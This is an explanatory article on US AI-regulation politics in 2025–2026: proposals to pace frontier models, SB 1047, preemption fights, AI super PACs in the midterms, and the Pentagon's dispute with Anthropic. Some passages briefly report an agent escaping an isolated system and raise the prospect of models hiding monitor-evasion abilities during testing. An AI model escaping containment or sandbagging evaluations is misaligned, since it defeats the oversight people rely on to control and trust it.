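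Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to relying on loss. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his figures.

His main objection is that loss measures only the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

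Companies could also cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. For example, a model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability during the test. Loss is a cruder measure, but Pachocki chose it partly because it is easier to calculate.

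The two companies agree on the principle but disagree about measurement. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself "without human oversight". Neither he nor Pachocki treated safety as a hindrance to innovation or a form of censorship.

### A return to 2023?

OpenAI had suggested a cap on progress before its November proposal. The proposal may resemble the language of 2023, but OpenAI's statements on the subject have changed since then.

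| Date | What Altman or OpenAI proposed | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Senate | Licences, standards and audits for the most capable models | A new federal agency |
| May 2023, essay | Possibly a limit on yearly progress, plus inspections | An international authority |
| March 2025, Action Plan | Cooperation with officials and protection from state laws | Nobody, since it was voluntary |
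| May 2025, Senate | A single, light federal approach | The federal government |
| November 2026, essay | Limits relative to people, with safeguards before each step | Not stated |

By this comparison, OpenAI has returned to the idea of limits but not to its earlier ideas about enforcement. The 2026 proposal is better in one way, because OpenAI has published its own scores on the measure it recommends. The 2023 essay suggested tracking computing power and energy use but gave no figures.

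AI developers never quite stopped talking about safety. In November 2025, while Trump's alliance with the industry was intact, OpenAI warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks from superintelligence, Outlook Business reported. OpenAI also expected a difficult economic transition and wanted more safety research (Rediff, 2025). Days later, Suleyman promised that Microsoft would build a "humanist superintelligence" to serve people. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and rivals to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". In 2025, developers kept writing about distant dangers while opposing rules that would affect them immediately.

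Alarming incidents explain the timing of the revival better than the Democrats' victory does, although companies could also see that voters were angry about AI. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated system. Amodei's essay and the accord also came before the vote, and the accord was Trump's own project, so the revival can't simply be a response to the election. Brockman, one of Trump's largest donors, signed the November proposal, so a person can support both Trump and limits on AI. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Brockman and Altman both think handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and safeguards.

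Developers have made sacrifices to back up some of their new language. A pause in training and the release of private figures are more convincing than a signature at the White House, even though the public has only OpenAI's word for what it gave up by pausing. Amodei has also moved from warnings to proposing principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out these principles and lists steps that Anthropic has already taken voluntarily.

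Sacks's accusation of capture also applies to common limits, but less well than it did to state laws. A plain cap would hurt the leading developers most, because they would reach it first and have to wait while their rivals caught up. The requirement to prove that safeguards work could instead favor the largest companies, which have the most staff to produce the proof. Whoever chooses what a limit measures also has an advantage. For example, a limit on pretraining would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which would suit any company whose strength is reinforcement learning.

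## Whether political alignment predicts support for AI rules

Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC and later called for limits on superintelligence. Many critics of the tech right would not expect one person to do both, because they reason roughly like this:

1. Many tech leaders have moved to the right.
2. The right opposes regulation.
3. AI developers will therefore resist rules on AI, and probably take less care over safety.

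Some famous investors and founders have become Republicans, but their employees have not. Even if every tech leader had switched, party would help predict a company's position on AI rules only if Republican leaders opposed them more often than Democratic leaders did. If nine in ten leaders from each party opposed a bill, knowing a leader's party wouldn't help predict their view of it.

### California's SB 1047

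In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations caused serious harm.

Elon Musk endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 26 August 2024, six weeks after he endorsed Trump. He described the decision as a "tough call" and said that he had argued for AI regulation for more than twenty years. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so he may have welcomed a law that would burden it. But the bill would also have covered his own company, xAI, which was training models on the same scale.

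Most of his competitors opposed the bill. OpenAI told Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should deal with the risks it addressed. Meta, which gave its models away for others to modify, worried about being liable for what those people did with them. Google also opposed it. Anthropic criticised the first version but tentatively supported an amended one (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

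The dispute over the bill was mainly among Democrats. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed it by large majorities, but Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "ill informed", and eight other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

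Investors also disagreed with others on their own political side. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI who supported Kamala Harris, opposed the bill, as did Marc Andreessen, who supported Trump. For politicians, a large local technology industry seems to have mattered more than party. Several of the bill's Democratic opponents in Congress represented the Bay Area.

### The votes on preemption

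In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have preempted most state AI laws by banning their enforcement for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter ban with him, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

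That result exaggerates how many Republicans disliked preemption, because the ban had no chance once Blackburn withdrew, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Events before the vote are better evidence. Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to work with Democrats against the ban, and 17 Republican governors had asked the Senate to drop it. Republicans had 53 senators, so four of them could defeat the proposal if every Democrat also voted no.

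Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Both attempts failed because of bipartisan opposition, according to NOTUS. Trump then signed his December 2025 order, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies that want preemption still need Congress to pass it.

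Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that Trump sided with industry lobbyists against consumers and advocates. It also cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. A majority that large must include many Trump voters.

Support for preemption is also a poor test of whether somebody wants strict rules. Supporters may want Congress to replace fifty weak state laws with one strong federal law, or to block state laws without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in 2026, contains preemption language. The day after the midterms, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a stronger bill within months, with mandatory testing of the most powerful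 models and narrower preemption.

Hashim expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they might need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump would still have to sign the bill. Hashim thought Trump might do so, because he hates losing and because AI companies would soften their opposition in case a Democrat became president.

### Conservatives against the AI companies

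Hawley wants federal oversight as well as a role for the states. In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Neither OpenAI nor Google asked for rules that strict that year.

Some of the industry's other opponents are further to the right. Amy Kremer helped organise the Trump rally that preceded the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Her group Humans First now campaigns against the AI companies and opposes preemption. In October 2025, Steve Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

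These conservatives have several reasons. Some think states should govern themselves, and some worry about children who confide in chatbots or workers who lose their jobs. Many already distrusted the companies. They accuse Google and Facebook of censoring conservatives on social media, so they have little reason to trust the same firms with more powerful technology.

The White House has pressured Republicans who disagree with it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia instead attacked the money of AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs" in his campaign for the state Senate, and won. In Florida, the Republican governor Ron DeSantis demanded state AI rules over Trump's objections.

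Trump's advisers were also divided. Just after the 2024 election, Transformer described some as strongly against AI regulation and others, notably Musk, as convinced that governments needed to act. The second step of the critics' argument therefore fits the administration's 2025 policy fairly well, but not the American right.

### Two networks of AI super PACs

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI rules in the 2026 midterms. Each has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

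| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main position | Light rules and one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites filings that identify the donors to Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that fifty different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an edge.

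Anthropic has given at least $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected with Public First, explaining that the group opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic forbade the nonprofit to spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because the group can use the donation for its other work and spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

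OpenAI's Brockman gave to Leading the Future personally. Brad Carson, the head of the opposing network, Public First Action, said that it had received donations from staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, according to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These donations complicate the common newspaper description of the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic. The CNBC report also says that both networks accept some guardrails, agree about protecting children, and differ mostly over preemption.

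The advertisements contain little about any of this. Before a Texas primary, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement praising Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it didn't mention AI, except for a hint about investing in technology to "defeat China". Meanwhile, Think Big promoted Democrats with money from the same donors. The network was evidently trying to win the support of whoever was likely to hold office.

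### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York's state assembly, helped write the RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI that the state's governor signed in December 2025. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future set out to defeat him in the Democratic primary.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, out of $50.7 million they spent on primaries nationwide. Other totals are higher. Sataua reports $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million spent for him by Public First. Rogelberg's total of $27 million includes spending by other groups that favour AI safety, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) likewise counts nearly $19 million from three committees on his side.

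Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Neither network had backed Lasher, though the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had supported him with $10 million. In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

Leading the Future had kept Bores, one of its best-known critics, out of Congress, but the candidate who won instead wanted the same laws. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a trade group for technology companies, told Rogelberg that Public First had missed its chance to boast of electing a champion of AI regulation. Bores said the race had moved a "minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics.

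It is unclear whether the spending against Bores caused his defeat. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favourite, and Bores had more AI money on his side than against him. The spending may have affected other politicians more. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future wanted to show legislators what would happen if they pushed for AI rules without consulting the industry.

### The results in November

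After the primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

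The table lists six of the races in which the networks took sides, based on reports by Sataua and by White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | For Darline Graham (R) | | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | For Aaron Flint (R) | | Sam Forstag (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | For Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
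| Colorado, 8th District | | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | | For Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | | For Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts |

In one Florida race, the network that wants light regulation backed the Democrat, while the network that wants stronger safeguards spent more than three times as much backing the Republican. Both choices were the opposite of what party stereotypes would suggest.

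The results followed party much more closely than AI policy. Democrats won five of the six races, and in Nebraska the Republican's opponent was an independent. Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its three races, and Public First in two of its four. With so few races and such a large national swing to the Democrats, these results can't show that voters preferred either network's view of AI.

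Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its best example was South Carolina, where Leading the Future and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on Graham, and Andrews used the spending against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". Stan also reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but those votes were about local building projects, not testing models for dangerous abilities.

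However, Landymore (2026) reports in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* that industry insiders did not see the elections as a rejection of their companies or of data centres. Hashim, who favours stronger rules, partly agrees, since he thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

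High success rates don't refute this criticism. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, could advertise a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI super PACs also put much of their money into seats that their candidates were certain to win. This spending may make a member of Congress grateful, but it doesn't show that the super PACs can defeat candidates they oppose.

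### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious conflict between Trump's government and an AI developer was over what limits a company may set on the government. The military was using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks under a defence contract. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

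In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to agree. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from what he called a "radical left, woke company". After the deadline, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The label prevents military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

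The government argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that no private company should have a veto. Officials said that they didn't plan to use Claude for either purpose and that the law already limited surveillance. They also feared that a supplier that disapproved of a mission could alter or disable its model partway through. The government has a good democratic argument. Missile manufacturers don't choose the targets, and most people would be alarmed if they tried to.

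Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to attack people without supervision. It also argued that surveillance law is out of date, because officials can buy data about people's movements and browsing, and AI can now combine it into a profile of almost anyone. The company said that its exceptions had never obstructed a mission and that it could not switch off Claude inside classified systems.

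The government's argument about democratic control is a good reason to end a contract and buy from someone else, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was a security threat. To show that, the government needed its other argument, about interference with the model, and the courts had to decide whether that was the government's real reason.

Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits. Critics doubted this because it allowed all lawful uses and relied heavily on existing law. OpenAI soon added stronger wording about surveillance. Still, OpenAI felt obliged to say it agreed with Anthropic, even though its president was one of Trump's largest donors.

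Hundreds of employees at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief as private individuals in support of Anthropic. Some conservatives also objected. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the government's action attempted corporate murder.

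Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. A federal judge in California suspended one designation in March, and in August the court ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

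Party may well explain how harshly the government reacted, since Amodei had backed Harris and Trump used the word "woke". It doesn't explain Anthropic's two limits, which a libertarian who fears the state could support as easily as a Democrat. Despite the quarrel, Anthropic joined the White House accord on AI safety four days after losing in Washington.

### Party support and positions compared

Musk's party loyalty is the clearest in the industry. The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026) estimates that he spent $474 million on the midterms. The next table compares him with other leaders. A dash means the person took no prominent public position.

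| Person and company | Party support | SB 1047 | Other AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Largest individual Republican donor in 2024 and 2026 | For | xAI sued California over a law on disclosing training data |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | Endorsed Trump in 2024 | Against | Fund Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Gave $25 million, with his wife, to MAGA Inc. | Company against | Funds Leading the Future; proposed limits on superintelligence in 2026 |
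| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Earlier gave to Democrats; $1 million to Trump's inauguration | Company against | Company asked for protection from state laws in 2025; proposed limits in 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Endorsed nobody in 2024 | Company against | Company funds its own AI super PAC |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Endorsed nobody in 2024 | Company against | Company asked for preemption in 2025 |
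| Vinod Khosla, investor | Supported Harris in 2024 | Against | – |
| Chris Larsen, cryptocurrency founder | Supported Harris in 2024 | – | Funds a super PAC that favours AI regulation |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Supported Harris in 2024 | Company tentatively for | Company opposes preemption without federal safeguards |

Among both Trump's supporters and Harris's, people disagreed about SB 1047. The table covers famous people chosen because their views are on record, so it can't show what proportion of Republicans in the industry oppose AI rules. But it does show that party is a poor predictor of the views of the leaders whose decisions matter most. Several other factors explain those views better in some cases.

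A company's business model helps explain what it objects to. Meta had a special reason to fear SB 1047 because it released its models for others to modify. An investment firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups will dislike almost any rule that makes starting a company more expensive. Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI’s Future* describes Meta's super PAC as separate from Leading the Future, which makes sense for a large firm whose interests differ from those of start-ups. But OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 1047 even though they sell similar products in similar ways.

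A company's size predicts its support for AI rules less well than the theory of regulatory capture suggests. Google and Meta fought a law that exempted every model costing less than $100 million, which they should have welcomed if large firms wanted rules to crush small ones. Anthropic was much smaller than either of them in 2024.

Beliefs about AI's danger predict positions on AI rules better than political alignment does, but only for people who see little danger. They have little reason to accept a law's burdens, while people who fear AI may still oppose a particular law. Andreessen thinks the risk of catastrophe is close to zero and opposes nearly every rule meant to prevent one. Musk and Amodei think the risk is considerable, and they supported SB 1047 despite their different politics. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but his company opposed the bill.

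Changes over time are easier to explain by who holds office. OpenAI asked a Democratic-led Senate for licensing rules in 2023 and a Republican-led one for a light approach in 2025. Yet Anthropic asked the Republican administration for more testing that same year. Hashim's forecast that companies will soften their opposition under a Democratic Congress offers a test of this explanation. If OpenAI's lobbyists support mandatory testing in 2027 after years of resisting it, fear of the new majority will be a likely reason, although the company could also cite its alarming incidents in 2026.

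The most useful information for guessing how an AI developer will respond to a new bill is what the bill would require the company to do and what its leaders have long believed about the dangers of AI. The leaders' political party is noticeably less useful.

### From politics to safety practice

A company's politics may show which officials will listen to it and which arguments it will use. For example, a developer close to Trump's White House will probably talk more about China than about human extinction. Large donations can also show which laws a company's owners want.

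Political donations and support for AI rules do not show how carefully a company tests its models. Musk warned about AI for years and supported SB 1047, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. xAI published the report the following month. Google's employees donated overwhelmingly to Harris, but earlier in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model, weeks before publishing any safety documentation for it.

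Those two cases concern publication, which outsiders can check. But a company may test a model thoroughly and publish late, or publish a long report about weak tests. To judge its testing, outsiders need to know which tests it ran before release, what they found, and whether independent evaluators had enough access to repeat them. It is hardest to learn how managers responded when a result was bad and a delay would have been expensive. Internal records, incident reports and employee testimony are much better evidence of that than donations or speeches.

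Anthropic needs the same scrutiny. In the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum in February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping training would help nobody if competitors carried on. He may have been right, but anyone who judged the company only by its quarrel with Trump would have missed the change.
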